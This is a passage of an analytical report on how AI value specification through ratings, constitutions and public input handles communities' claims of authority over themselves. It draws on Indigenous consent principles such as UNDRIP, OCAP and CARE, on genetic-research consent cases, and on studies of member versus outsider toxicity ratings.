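# Communities' Claims of Authority over Themselves When AI Values Are Set by Public Input

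## What is being aggregated and what communities claim

Value specification means deciding how an AI system should behave, then writing that down or training it into the system. People ask language models such as ChatGPT and Claude about religion, illness, politics and other people's customs. The companies that build the models decide much of what counts as a good answer, but they also draw on the judgments of paid raters, survey panels and participants in online votes.

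Some communities object to letting public input settle matters that concern them. An Indigenous nation may hold that it alone decides who hears about its ceremonies. A disabled people's organisation may hold that non-disabled raters have no right to decide how a model describes disabled lives. An authority claim is a claim of this kind, that a community as a body should settle certain questions about itself. Such claims fit badly into a procedure that counts individuals, and how badly depends on why the community claims authority, over what, and how much.

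### How human judgments reach a model

One route runs through ratings. A rater sees a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one. From a large pile of such picks the developer fits a reward model, a second program that gives any response a numerical score. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The method goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the standard version, which rests on a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. With r(A) for the score of response A, the scores should satisfy:

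share of raters who prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If three quarters of raters prefer A to B, A's score is about 1.1 higher (the natural logarithm of 3), and if 99 in 100 do, it is about 4.6 higher. The formula has no term for who the remaining raters were or why they disagreed.

Treating disagreement between raters as error is harmless for many tasks. Raters who compare two answers to a sum mostly want the same thing, and an odd choice is a mistake. But Halpern and colleagues point out that the method treats every disagreement this way, because it assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their conflicts are noise around a truth they all share. When raters differ over values, fitting the scores amounts to holding a vote under a rule that nobody debated.

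The other route is a constitution, a written set of principles that developers use to train or judge a model's behaviour. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude uses the document to produce training material, including rankings of possible responses, so Claude now does some of the work that raters do. OpenAI's constitution, the Model Spec, contains hard rules that neither users nor developers can override and a larger set of defaults that they can. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the latest revision, in October 2026, kept most rules as defaults.

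Outsiders can contribute to a constitution too. In a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic trained a model on principles drawn from a public vote. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked sample responses. OpenAI turned their disagreements with its Model Spec into proposed amendments, then adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. Somebody still has to combine many people's views into one text, so writing principles down does not remove the voting problem.

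An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's judgments into one collective result, such as majority vote or averaging. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of these rules. Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect "that weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". This comes close to naming a rule, but Altman did not say what the weights should be.

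OpenAI concedes that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone, and offers personalisation partly for that reason. Personalisation makes disagreement matter less for users who want different answers themselves, but it does little for a community that objects to the answers other people get. If a member tells her own ChatGPT not to describe her community's ceremonies, a stranger's ChatGPT will still describe them.

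Ratings, surveys and votes also collect the judgments of individuals, whereas a claim of authority comes from a collective body. More experimental designs collect individual judgments too. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) tested AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf, with 746 human participants, and each agent represented one person. Aggregating the ratings of a nation's members gives their average opinion, which may differ from what the nation's council would decide after a week of debate.

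### Four grounds for an authority claim

Members of a community usually know more about it than outsiders do. This is the least demanding ground for authority, because it gives members only the standing that any expert has. That standing belongs to individuals, covers only what they actually know better, and can be defeated by good evidence. An anthropologist who has spent thirty years with a community may understand its ceremonies better than its teenagers do, and on this ground alone her word about the ceremonies should count for more than theirs.

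A different reason is that members bear the harm when a model gets things wrong. This reason applies even if the people harmed have no special knowledge and are not organised. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) comes close to giving this reason. It objects that developers treat affected communities as sources of data, and proposes that, for high-risk uses, paid community bodies have authority over what evaluators test first and what standard a system must meet before release. Harm is a difficult basis for exclusive control because other people usually have something at stake as well. A rule that protects one group from harm may leave others without information they need, and then the two stakes have to be compared.

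A community can also own a song, a medicine or a ceremony, and its customs may restrict who can perform it or hear about it. An owner can refuse without proving damage, just as the owner of a private diary can refuse publication without proving that it would hurt. It also doesn't matter whether an outside scholar understands the material better. Ownership covers only the knowledge itself, not outsiders' opinions of the community or a historian's account of its wars. Much of what communities regard as theirs has been in print for decades, sometimes because a visitor published it without asking. Publication does not obviously end the claim, but it makes a remedy much harder to design.

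Finally, a community may claim authority because it governs itself. A town council can set parking rules without showing that its residents are experts on traffic, and an Indigenous nation with its own institutions can claim the same authority over its internal affairs. Free, prior and informed consent, the standard in Indigenous rights law, draws mainly on self-government and ownership, as do the CARE principles for Indigenous data. Many communities can't fully base their claims on self-government. Deaf people have associations and Hindus have temples, but neither group has a body with recognised power to decide for all its members. Even when a nation has such a body, the limits of its jurisdiction are open to dispute. If someone on another continent asks a chatbot about one of the nation's ceremonies, the nation can claim that the matter is its own affair, but the person asking can object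 that the conversation is private.

One of these grounds can hold when another fails, and people on both sides confuse them. An advocate may defend a veto by arguing that members know more than outsiders, but that only supports giving members' views extra weight. A critic may show that members are sometimes wrong about their own history and conclude that the whole claim fails, even though the community based it on ownership.

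### What a claim can be about

Some claims concern **facts about the group**. Textbooks long taught that the Aboriginal people of Tasmania died out with a woman named Truganini in 1876, but thousands of their descendants live there today. If a schoolchild asks a model whether Aboriginal Tasmanians still exist, that is a factual question, and neither a public vote nor a resolution by the community makes the answer true. Members' knowledge counts as evidence, along with family records and archives. But the answer also depends partly on who counts as Aboriginal, and a self-governing people may claim the authority to decide that as well as to give evidence.

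**Portrayal** has many acceptable answers and no single correct one. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) considers video-game characters who belong to real communities and whose lines a language model writes. It proposes that each community train the model's portrayal of its own characters, using existing data or labels its members produce, and give the game company the resulting adjustment to the model but not the underlying data. The company would keep control of the plot. Other groups would not have to agree, because how one community's characters speak takes nothing from anyone else. That argument is persuasive for a game but weaker for a general chatbot, where a flattering portrayal could become a false one.

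Even a respectful developer can misrepresent a community by how it poses the question. The anthropologist Webb Keane told the Associated Press, in the article Fortune carried, that treating religions as sources of extractable moral rules suits scriptural, mostly Abrahamic faiths but risks distorting those whose followers do not see them primarily as systems of ethics. Asking a panel to vote on each religion's "principles" therefore misdescribes some religions before any votes are cast.

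A claim over **the use of a community's knowledge** often arises before there is any model behaviour to rate. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, gathered hundreds of hours of recorded speech in the Māori language to build its own speech recognition tools. It declined to give the recordings to outside companies because it was concerned about who would get the data and on what terms. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) counts data collection among the stages of development where collective input belongs, along with the earlier decision about whether to build the system. Voting on a model's finished responses comes too late to influence either decision.

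**General rules that affect the group** also affect everybody else. Not Dead Yet, a disability rights organisation, campaigns against legal assisted dying because it believes such laws endanger disabled people. A rule on how a model answers questions about assisted dying matters to its members, but it matters just as much to a terminally ill person who wants to know what the law allows. The group has a serious claim on the ground of harm but none on the ground of ownership, and it is difficult to see how one community's self-government could extend to everyone's conversations about death.

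### The panel example

A hypothetical case helps compare responses to such claims. A developer asks 1,000 participants whether they agree with a proposed rule that "the AI should explain any community's ceremonies in full to anyone who asks." Forty participants belong to a community whose customs restrict who may learn about its ceremonies. The rule is supported by 90% of the 960 outsiders and 10% of the 40 members.

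| | Participants | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 960 | 864 | 96 |
| Members | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | 868 | 132 |

Overall agreement is 86.8%, which most people would call a consensus. It would have been 86.4% if all 40 members had objected and 90.4% if all had approved, so their votes could change the result by at most four percentage points. Most of the objectors are outsiders, so a developer who looked only at the totals would have no reason to suspect that the opposition was linked to one community.

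The votes also don't record members' reasons. The 36 who disagree with the rule might think that the AI will get the ceremonies wrong, fear what strangers will do with the information, or believe that the decision to share the knowledge is theirs. Any scheme that lets the community decide as a body also has to account for the four members who agree with the rule.

### Powers a scheme could grant

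An equal vote is at the bottom of the scale. Each member's vote counts once, the rule passes with 86.8%, and the claim of authority has no effect.

**Extra weight** counts each member's vote more than once. Triple weight lowers agreement to 81.1%. For the rule to lose its majority, each member's vote would have to count for more than 24 outsiders' votes, because at 24 the 40 members carry as much weight as the other 960 people. Since weights small enough to look like a correction change little in a case this lopsided, changing the outcome requires a weight so large that it effectively gives members the final say.

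**A duty to consult** obliges the developer to hear the community before it decides. It ranks above extra weight here because it addresses the community as a body, through whoever speaks for it, and because a decision made without consultation would be improper whatever the count. It can still look weaker, since a developer may listen politely and then do what it had planned. Voluntary consultation is more common. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes talks with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes these talks might inform Claude's constitution, but it does not promise the groups any part in the decision. In Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, one participant in Anthropic's meetings said that people there were keen to listen, but that there was also a question of what to do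 with the information.

**A veto** lets the community stop an option without choosing what replaces it. In the panel example, a veto blocks the rule, but the model will still answer questions about ceremonies based on its training. Unless the developer also sets a cautious fallback, the veto may not change what strangers learn. Because the rule covers *any* community's ceremonies, this community's veto would also block full explanations of a festival whose hosts want publicity.

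**The final say**, which social choice theory calls decisiveness, is the power to determine the collective answer whatever others think. A community with this power can reject the proposed rule and replace it, for instance with a rule that the AI should give only the account the community has published. It can also adopt a rule that most outsiders oppose, which it could not do with only a veto. The claim in the panel example supports this power over the community's own ceremonies at most, so the developer would first have to split the proposed rule.

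Somebody has to decide which of these powers a community gets. Bachmann and colleagues accept that different groups' preferences may deserve different weights at different stages, and they want those weights to be set democratically, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advice. That seems reasonable for a claim based on knowledge or harm, since outsiders can judge who knows more and who stands to suffer. But a self-governing nation has grounds to refuse the arrangement altogether, because if the general public decides how much authority the nation has over its own ceremonies, the public holds the authority the nation was claiming.

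## What collective consent principles ask for

Indigenous peoples wrote rules for claims like these long before language models existed, mostly because of disputes over land, survey data and blood samples. The rules are based on community consent, which a community gives or withholds collectively, through its own institutions. Community consent differs from what some AI researchers call societal consent, which they infer from individuals' attitudes across a whole population.

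### The UN Declaration

The UN General Assembly adopted the *United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* in September 2007 (reprinted in Department of Justice Canada, 2020). It is a resolution, not a treaty, and its duties fall on states. Article 19 obliges a state to consult the peoples concerned "in order to obtain their free, prior and informed consent" before it adopts laws or administrative measures that may affect them. Article 32 uses nearly the same wording for projects that affect their lands and resources, such as mines.

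Under article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, Indigenous peoples have the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their heritage, traditional knowledge and cultural expressions, along with intellectual property in them. The article sets out no consent procedure. Article 11 does require states to provide redress for cultural or spiritual property taken without consent or against the people's own laws, so much of the protection for knowledge comes after it has been taken.

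The right to consent belongs to the people as a whole. Individual members can neither hold nor exercise it, according to *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), a study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the UN Human Rights Council. In the panel example, even if all 40 members had approved the rule about ceremonies, the developer would not have had their community's consent.

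The effect of a refusal depends on the article of the Declaration, and for states it is disputed. A private company that ignores a refusal breaches no duty in the Declaration, but it may face other pressure. The Expert Mechanism notes that the UN Global Compact, a UN scheme for responsible business, advises its members not to go ahead with a project once a people has withheld consent. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's lender to private business, has a standard that calls for consent to projects that use a people's cultural knowledge commercially. This is close to what an AI company does, though the standard applies only to projects the lender finances.

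The Declaration gives peoples less power over how others portray them, and articles 15 and 16 do not require their consent to a portrayal. Under article 15, public information should appropriately reflect the dignity and diversity of their cultures, and states must consult them when combating prejudice. Article 16 obliges states only to encourage private media to reflect Indigenous diversity, without limiting freedom of expression.

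### OCAP and CARE

In 1998 a committee steering a health survey of First Nations and Inuit in Canada adopted the principles of ownership, control and access, and soon added possession. According to the First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* (2022), a First Nation owns its cultural knowledge, data and information collectively, just as a person owns personal information. Control extends to every stage of research that affects the nation. Access entitles the nation to data about itself wherever they are kept, and possession means that it physically holds them.

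Possession matters so much because OCAP is not a statute and a breach carries no penalty of its own. A nation that keeps its own records can refuse to hand them over, but it has to negotiate if a ministry holds them. On its website, the First Nations Information Governance Centre argues that Western law has no concept of a community's rights in its information. First Nations have filled the gap with their own privacy laws, research review committees and data-sharing agreements. The Centre also says the principles are specific to First Nations, so a developer can't adopt OCAP as its policy for Indigenous peoples in general.

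*The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) draws on OCAP to set out four global principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Participants at a 2018 workshop in Botswana drafted them to complement the FAIR principles, under which scientists make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE also addresses who has authority over the data. The rights belong to Indigenous peoples and their nations. An Indigenous charity or health service may work for a nation, but it has no sovereignty of its own.

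Carroll and colleagues apply CARE to ancestral knowledge, information about land, and census and health records, whoever collected them. They also include information about non-Indigenous people who live in the community. Under CARE, Indigenous nations should set the rules for governing this data, but when others hold it, the principles provide for active involvement in decisions, not sole control. No body enforces the principles, so the effect of a community's refusal depends on whether the institution holding the data has adopted them.

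One of their examples of what adoption might involve is a 2019 directive from the Smithsonian Institution, which runs national museums in the United States. The directive marks out sensitive content in the institution's digital holdings, including material that is private to particular clans or that viewers need a certain level of knowledge to understand. Curators can then treat this content differently from the rest of a collection that the museums are opening to the public.

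### Te Hiku Media's licence

Five tribes of New Zealand's far north collectively own Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that kept its speech recordings from outside companies. In *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), the broadcaster, under its full name Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika, describes itself as the *kaitiaki*, or guardian, of those recordings rather than their owner. It must respect the people the recordings came from, and any benefit from the data goes back to them.

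The Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence turns this idea into a contract, with separate versions for different tools. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, reports that the licence for Te Hiku's language-processing interface forbids using it for surveillance or tracking, to build Māori language datasets, to mine Māori data, or for anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty. Users must sign a legally binding agreement before they get access. Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, applicants' intentions must also fit Māori customs and values, and applicants keep guardianship of any data they submit.

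A version of Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* for its pronunciation app adds individual consent. Recordings stay on the speaker's device unless the speaker chooses to share them. Te Hiku becomes the guardian of any shared recordings and may use them only in ways that fit Māori values and support the language.

Te Hiku can refuse applicants and enforce its contract against users who break it. This is a firmer remedy than OCAP or CARE provides, but a contract binds only the people who sign it. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, on web audio that by OpenAI's own count included more than 1,300 hours of Māori. Te Hiku objected publicly but had no contract with OpenAI to enforce. Kukutai points out that New Zealand's Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy.

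### A consent process, step by step

The Expert Mechanism describes consent as a negotiation that continues from the first idea for a project through its follow-up. If the developer in the panel example applied the study's requirements to its rule about ceremonies, the process would run roughly as follows.

1. The developer approaches the community before it has drafted the rule, while it could still drop the idea.
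2. The community decides who speaks for it and helps to design the talks, using its own consultation protocol if it has one.
3. The developer explains what it proposes and why, what harm could follow, and whether it could reverse the change later. It does so in a language that members understand, and the community receives resources for technical advice without giving up its independence.
4. The community deliberates by its own procedures, for as long as it needs. It can propose a different rule.
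5. The community agrees, refuses or attaches conditions. It can also withhold consent for the time being because the process was faulty.
6. Both sides sign a written agreement that covers each part of the plan and records any disagreement within the community.
7. They monitor the results together, renew the agreement at set times, and have somewhere to take disputes.

Collective consent principles ask for far more than the listening sessions that AI companies hold now, and parts of them would be difficult even for a willing developer to meet. Unlike a mining company, which can say how deep it will dig, a developer can't predict every answer that a rule will produce. It can train a model to stop discussing a ceremony, but it can't easily guarantee that the knowledge is gone. It may also release a new model within months, which could apply the same rule differently. Consent to a rule would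 therefore have to be limited to particular uses and lapse unless the community renewed it.

### The dispute over a veto

Governments and Indigenous organisations disagree about whether a state may proceed when an Indigenous people refuses consent. The wording of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives governments a good argument that it may. Articles 19 and 32 require states to consult "in order to obtain" consent, whereas articles 10 and 29 prohibit relocation and the storage of hazardous materials without it. This suggests that the drafters chose the weaker wording deliberately. A 1994 draft would also have required states to obtain consent before adopting measures that affect Indigenous peoples, but the final text is weaker.

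Indigenous organisations reply that a state that consults, hears a refusal and proceeds anyway has not respected the right to consent. The Expert Mechanism leans toward this view. It says peoples are entitled to withhold consent, and a state that proceeds without it enters "a legal grey area". The state must then prove that its decision is necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory, and making money is not a good enough reason. The Expert Mechanism also objects that arguing about a "veto" undermines the concept of consent. That seems a little evasive, since a government that has been refused consent needs to know whether it may proceed.

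James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, wrote in *Analysis of the duty of States to consult with indigenous peoples* (2009) that consultation does not give Indigenous peoples a general veto, but that there is a strong presumption that a measure needs their consent if it would have a significant, direct impact on their lives or lands. Peru's government used his rejection of a general veto to support an amendment that would let the state decide whenever consultation ended without agreement, as Anaya recorded in his response (UN Special Rapporteur on the rights of indigenous peoples, 2010). He was still trying to correct the belief that consent is about "who wins" in a later interview, *The State Does Not Lose Sovereignty If It Respects Indigenous Rights* (Salazar, 2013).

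In *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada held that land under recognised Indigenous title may not be used without the community's consent unless the government can justify overriding the community. According to the Expert Mechanism's summary of the test, the government must have consulted, must pursue a compelling and substantial objective, must act proportionately and must not substantially deprive future generations of the land's benefits. Canada passed a law in 2021 to implement the Declaration, and in 2024 the Supreme Court described that law as incorporating the Declaration into Canadian law.

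More recent rulings have enforced the process without treating a refusal as final. In February 2025 the Federal Court considered a nuclear waste facility planned at Chalk River, Ontario, which Kebaowek First Nation opposed. Although article 29 contains a flat prohibition, Justice Julie Blackhawk held that consent means a right to a robust process aimed at agreement, not a veto. She found that the nation had not had such a process and ordered further consultation. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories, the company behind the facility, appealed. In December 2025 a majority of British Columbia's Court of Appeal found the province's system for registering mineral claims inconsistent with article 32. Prospectors could register claims online without anyone consulting the First Nations concerned, so the case did not depend on what effect a refusal would have.

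If a veto is the power to stop an option, part of this dispute is about whether that power has to be absolute. Under *Tsilhqot'in*, title-holding nations have a veto that the government can override if it persuades a court. An AI developer could similarly promise to respect refusals except where it had a compelling objective, but no court would routinely review its reasons, so the developer would be judging its own objectives.

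### The Havasupai case and consent in genetics

Research ethics is a closer comparison than mining because the dispute is over knowledge. In the early 1990s, researchers from Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai Tribe, a small nation in the Grand Canyon with high rates of diabetes. The donors understood that the research was about diabetes, though the consent form referred more broadly to behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia. The migration work contradicted the tribe's account of its origins in the canyon.

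Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, found out in 2003 when she attended a student's doctoral defence at the university. The tribe banned university researchers from its reservation and sued. In 2010 the university's governing board settled, paying $700,000 to 41 members and returning the remaining samples.

The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the tribe had a right separate from its members' rights. Individual consent covers much of what went wrong, since each donor could complain that researchers had exceeded the terms. But the migration study also made claims about the ancestors of people who had not given blood or signed a consent form, and only the tribe could have objected on their behalf. The First Nations Information Governance Centre lists the diabetes study among the reasons for creating OCAP. But the later uses of the blood came to light five years after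 OCAP began, so they look more like support for the principles than a reason for creating them.

Geneticists had already discussed group consent by then. In 1997 the North American committee of the Human Genome Diversity Project, a plan to sample DNA from populations around the world, proposed a model protocol that would require researchers to get permission from a group's own authorities as well as from each donor. A group could therefore stop the research, but it could not commit any member to give blood. The Navajo Nation went further in 2002 and declared a moratorium on genetic research in its territory. Letting a community's council license the use of every member's stories would remove the individual's right to refuse, which the 1997 protocol protected.

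### Juengst's objection

The bioethicist Eric Juengst argued in *Groups as Gatekeepers to Genomic Research* (1998) that seeking permission from groups was confused, hazardous and useless. Population geneticists study groups of people who have tended to have children with one another. Nobody can identify such a group until the research is under way, and it has no council that could consent. Researchers who ask a tribe or ethnic group to stand in for it encourage the idea that social identities are biological, which exposes the tribe or ethnic group to stigma. Asking permission also gives the group little protection, because if one community refuses, researchers can sample its relatives elsewhere and publish findings that apply to both.

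Morris Foster and Richard Sharp defended a more modest version of community review for genetic studies, arguing that community discussion can uncover risks outsiders would miss, even if it can't prevent all of them. The Havasupai case supports them, since an early conversation with the tribe would probably have revealed that research on its origins was sensitive. The legal scholar Rebecca Tsosie's work on tribal sovereignty suggests a different reply. Tribes are governments, so their authority over research on their land does not depend on whether they form a genetic unit. Similarly, a town may refuse a film crew a permit even if the crew can film the same hills from the next valley.

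Juengst's worry about mismatched groups is weaker for rules about AI. A community that objects to a model explaining its ceremonies is a social group making a claim about its social life, and no hidden biological population is involved. The mismatch returns when several peoples share a ceremony and one of them is happy to publish it. His argument that permission is useless is stronger for AI, because a model can learn the ceremony from a neighbour's website or an old ethnography. Tsosie's reply shows that a nation may refuse to take part, but it doesn't fully answer this argument, because a nation that doesn't want a chatbot to explain its ceremony needs its refusal to prevent that.

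### Current demands on AI developers

UN bodies and Indigenous technologists have begun to apply these principles explicitly to AI. *Ensuring Indigenous Peoples' rights in the age of AI*, from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, reports that the Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues called in 2025 for Indigenous Peoples to be meaningfully included in the development, governance and application of AI. Miole and Park (2026), giving their own views and not the UN's in the magazine *UN Chronicle*, want consent throughout the design, deployment, evaluation and revision of AI systems. They also want Indigenous people on the bodies that set standards, audit systems and decide what kinds of AI are acceptable in Indigenous contexts, and they say some knowledge should never be digitised.

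In October 2026 UNESCO published conclusions from a meeting it convened with Microsoft and The GovLab, a research group. According to the summary in AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), the conclusions were that communities should have decision-making power from the earliest stages of design. They would exercise it through "data commons", shared arrangements in which they set the conditions for using their linguistic and cultural data. The conclusions are not binding, and the practical follow-up is a six-month training programme for five or six Indigenous-led projects.

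Some technologists prefer to keep their distance from the large companies. In IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence*, Peter-Lucas Jones of Te Hiku Media compares data to land and warns that people who lose control of their data will be landless in the digital world too. The Māori technologist Amber Craig says in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) that companies will take Māori knowledge and sell it back to Māori. She wants data to stay in Māori hands, and her community is looking for ways to recover what others have already taken.

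Most of these demands concern who holds the data and who sits on the governing body. Miole and Park come nearest to value specification when they ask for a say in what kinds of AI are acceptable, but that is less than a right to approve each of a system's answers. Anyone who wants to extend the consent principles to a model's behaviour has to argue for doing so.

### What carries over to model behaviour

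A refusal works best on material that only the community holds. If elders have never let anyone record a ceremony and a developer respects their refusal, the model will have no information about the ceremony, and outsiders lose nothing they had before. If the ceremony is already in print, the community can still ask for restraint, such as having the model leave out certain details or pass on the community's conditions.

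Kukutai describes how communities can attach such conditions to items in public collections by adding digital tags called Traditional Knowledge labels. The Passamaquoddy tribe has done this with wax cylinder recordings from 1890 in the US Library of Congress. The labels have no legal force, but a developer could train a model to follow them.

A rule about a model's behaviour also affects people who have never dealt with the community. A nation that refuses a mine keeps a company off its land, but if it stops a model from explaining a published ceremony, it limits what a student in Lisbon can learn from the model. Article 46 of the Declaration offers some guidance. It permits limits on Indigenous rights only where the law provides for them and they are strictly necessary, for example to respect the rights of others. The student's curiosity about a secret initiation is a weak reason to override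 the people who perform it, but her interest in a nation's wars or in how its council spends money is a much stronger one.

Some of the data principles would give communities too much control if a developer applied them literally to a chatbot's answers. OCAP includes control over how others interpret information, and the CARE definition of Indigenous data covers census and health statistics. Partners in a research project can negotiate over what a paper will say, but the same power over a chatbot used by millions would let a council suppress accurate but unflattering figures, or criticism from its own members.

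Anaya's test for when to consult also works well for AI values. He recognised that almost every law affects Indigenous peoples along with everyone else, so he limited the duty to decisions that may affect them "in ways not felt by others in society". Under this test, a rule about the length of a model's answers would not require consultation, but the rule in the panel example would. Although that rule mentions no particular people, it exposes communities with restricted ceremonies to a harm that others don't face.

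Getting consent to that rule from everyone it affects would be harder. Carroll and colleagues put the number of distinct Indigenous cultures at more than 5,000, and any one of them could block the rule for all the others. If each community had its own version of the rule, the developer could negotiate with one body at a time, although people may dispute who belongs to a nation and who speaks for it.

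Communities without a governing body, such as Deaf people and Hindus, could still ask developers for early notice, full information and a written record of what was agreed, since those are sensible ways to consult anyone. But the Declaration bases the right to withhold consent on the self-determination of peoples, so a community that does not claim to govern itself would need another argument for that right.

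## Whether a community knows itself better than outsiders do

A community without a governing body can still reasonably claim to know more about itself than most people on a survey panel do. Self-governing nations often make the same claim. Researchers can partly test it by comparing members' judgments with those of outsiders and, more recently, of language models.

### The argument from knowledge

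The philosophical case begins with standpoint theory. Jacobin's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022), an interview with the philosopher, traces the theory to Marxism and the women's liberation movement. Marxists held that workers could see features of capitalism that owners had reason to overlook, and feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding made a similar argument about women. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, Táíwò borrows a textbook summary of the theory: knowledge depends on social position, marginalised people have advantages in gaining some kinds of it, and research should reflect both. Many standpoint theorists add that people gain this advantage only by working out, usually together, what their experience shows.

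Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) explains why such knowledge may not reach anyone else. In testimonial injustice, a listener believes a speaker less because of prejudice. In hermeneutical injustice, people can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society has no concept for it. Fricker's example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor's repeated advances and struggled to say why. Women who met to discuss cases like hers coined the term "sexual harassment". A ratings panel can go wrong in a similar way if its form lists insults and threats but has no box for pity, which many disabled people resent.

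Together these ideas support an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. What people learn depends partly on their social position.
2. Members of a marginalised community meet evidence about their own lives that outsiders seldom meet.
3. Outsiders tend to discount what members say, or lack the concepts to understand it.
4. Anyone who wants accurate answers should give more credence to better-informed people and correct for unfair discounting.
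5. So on questions about the community, a developer should give a member's judgment more credence than an outsider's.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The second does most of the work, and how far it holds depends on the question.

### What members are likely to know

Members can best say what a term or practice means to them, because their own usage partly settles the answer. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an online comment that sarcastically has Jesus telling people to love their neighbours unless the neighbours are gay. Four out of five raters who were neither African American nor LGBTQ called it toxic, but none of the five LGBTQ raters did, presumably because they recognised the joke's target. On dialect, *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports that members of the speech community saw more emotion than outsiders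 did in tweets written in African American Vernacular English, except for disgust, which outsiders saw more often in tweets with heavy dialect.

A person also has almost final authority on whether a remark hurt her. She has less authority on whether it would hurt other members of her community, and no special authority on whether it will cause damage that nobody feels at the time. Outsiders can recognise some harms without any special experience. If a model tells a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done, a sighted cook can tell that this is dangerous.

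Members may have evidence about **their community's history** that historians lack, but outside evidence can also prove members wrong. Thomas Jefferson enslaved Sally Hemings, and some of her descendants long said that he had fathered her children. Most historians dismissed the story until 1998, when a DNA study linked a male-line descendant of her youngest son to Jefferson's family. Descendants of Thomas Woodson had an equally firm tradition that he was Jefferson and Hemings's first child, but the same study found no such link for them. Historians should have taken both families seriously, but they could not have distinguished the two cases by family testimony alone.

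Members' advantage over outsiders is least reliable on the causes of their problems. After Flint, Michigan, switched its water supply in 2014, residents noticed within a month that their tap water was discoloured and smelled bad. The state's environmental agency, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe, and its report on lead levels left out two contaminated samples. The residents were right that something was wrong, but nobody can see or smell lead in water. Táíwò describes how they distributed sample kits to their neighbours and worked with outside scientists, whose laboratories supplied proof of the contamination.

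### Comparing members' ratings with outsiders'

Most measurements concern offensive text, which developers already pay people to judge. Goyal and colleagues formed three pools of American raters: one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 news comments. Overall, the pools differed little. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were about 4% lower than the LGBTQ pool's and not detectably different from the African American pool's. The largest gap was in labeling threats, where the control pool's odds were 29% lower than the African American pool's.

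The small averages understate how much the pools disagreed, because the disagreements ran in both directions. On about one comment in eight, a community pool's average toxicity score differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of those comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools' averages matched. With only five raters per pool, some of the gaps must be due to chance, but there is no obvious reason why chance gaps would be more common on comments about identity.

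Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, trained a system to predict which group a text targeted and how raters from that group would score it. Adding information about raters' demographics and online experience cut its average error on the group's mean rating from 0.76 to 0.59 points on a five-point scale. A rater's race was among the most useful pieces of information, but their opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem was just as useful. Some of what looks like community knowledge may therefore be a difference in attitude that cuts across communities.

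Members and outsiders disagree more when every text is about a particular group. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) had 828 Americans rate 6,822 artificial posts about eight groups. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders judged whether each post would be toxic to that group, and the two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders usually saw more harm than members did, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ people and Jews, but they tended to miss harm in posts about Asians. A developer who assumed that outsiders always underestimate harm would move further from members' judgments for several of these groups.

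Suvarna and colleagues treat the members' ratings as correct, so outsiders who disagree with them are wrong by definition. That is reasonable for judging how members would react. But the study doesn't show that members know more about anything else, such as whether a post will lead to violence, because it has no independent record of what happened after the posts.

Members may also have knowledge that they don't use in a rating task. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, recruited 104 people to rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender and sexuality. Half had direct experience of the subject, and their harm ratings were no different from the other half's. But people who first talked to a chatbot about their own lives gave an average harm rating of 3.12 out of 5, against 2.78 for those who did not. Ratings may have risen only because the chat led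 people to think the researchers were looking for harm. However, people who had the chat also agreed with one another less, which Munir and colleagues take as a sign that they were drawing on different experiences. If so, the result fits the standpoint theorists' view that experience yields knowledge only after some reflection.

### Disagreement among members

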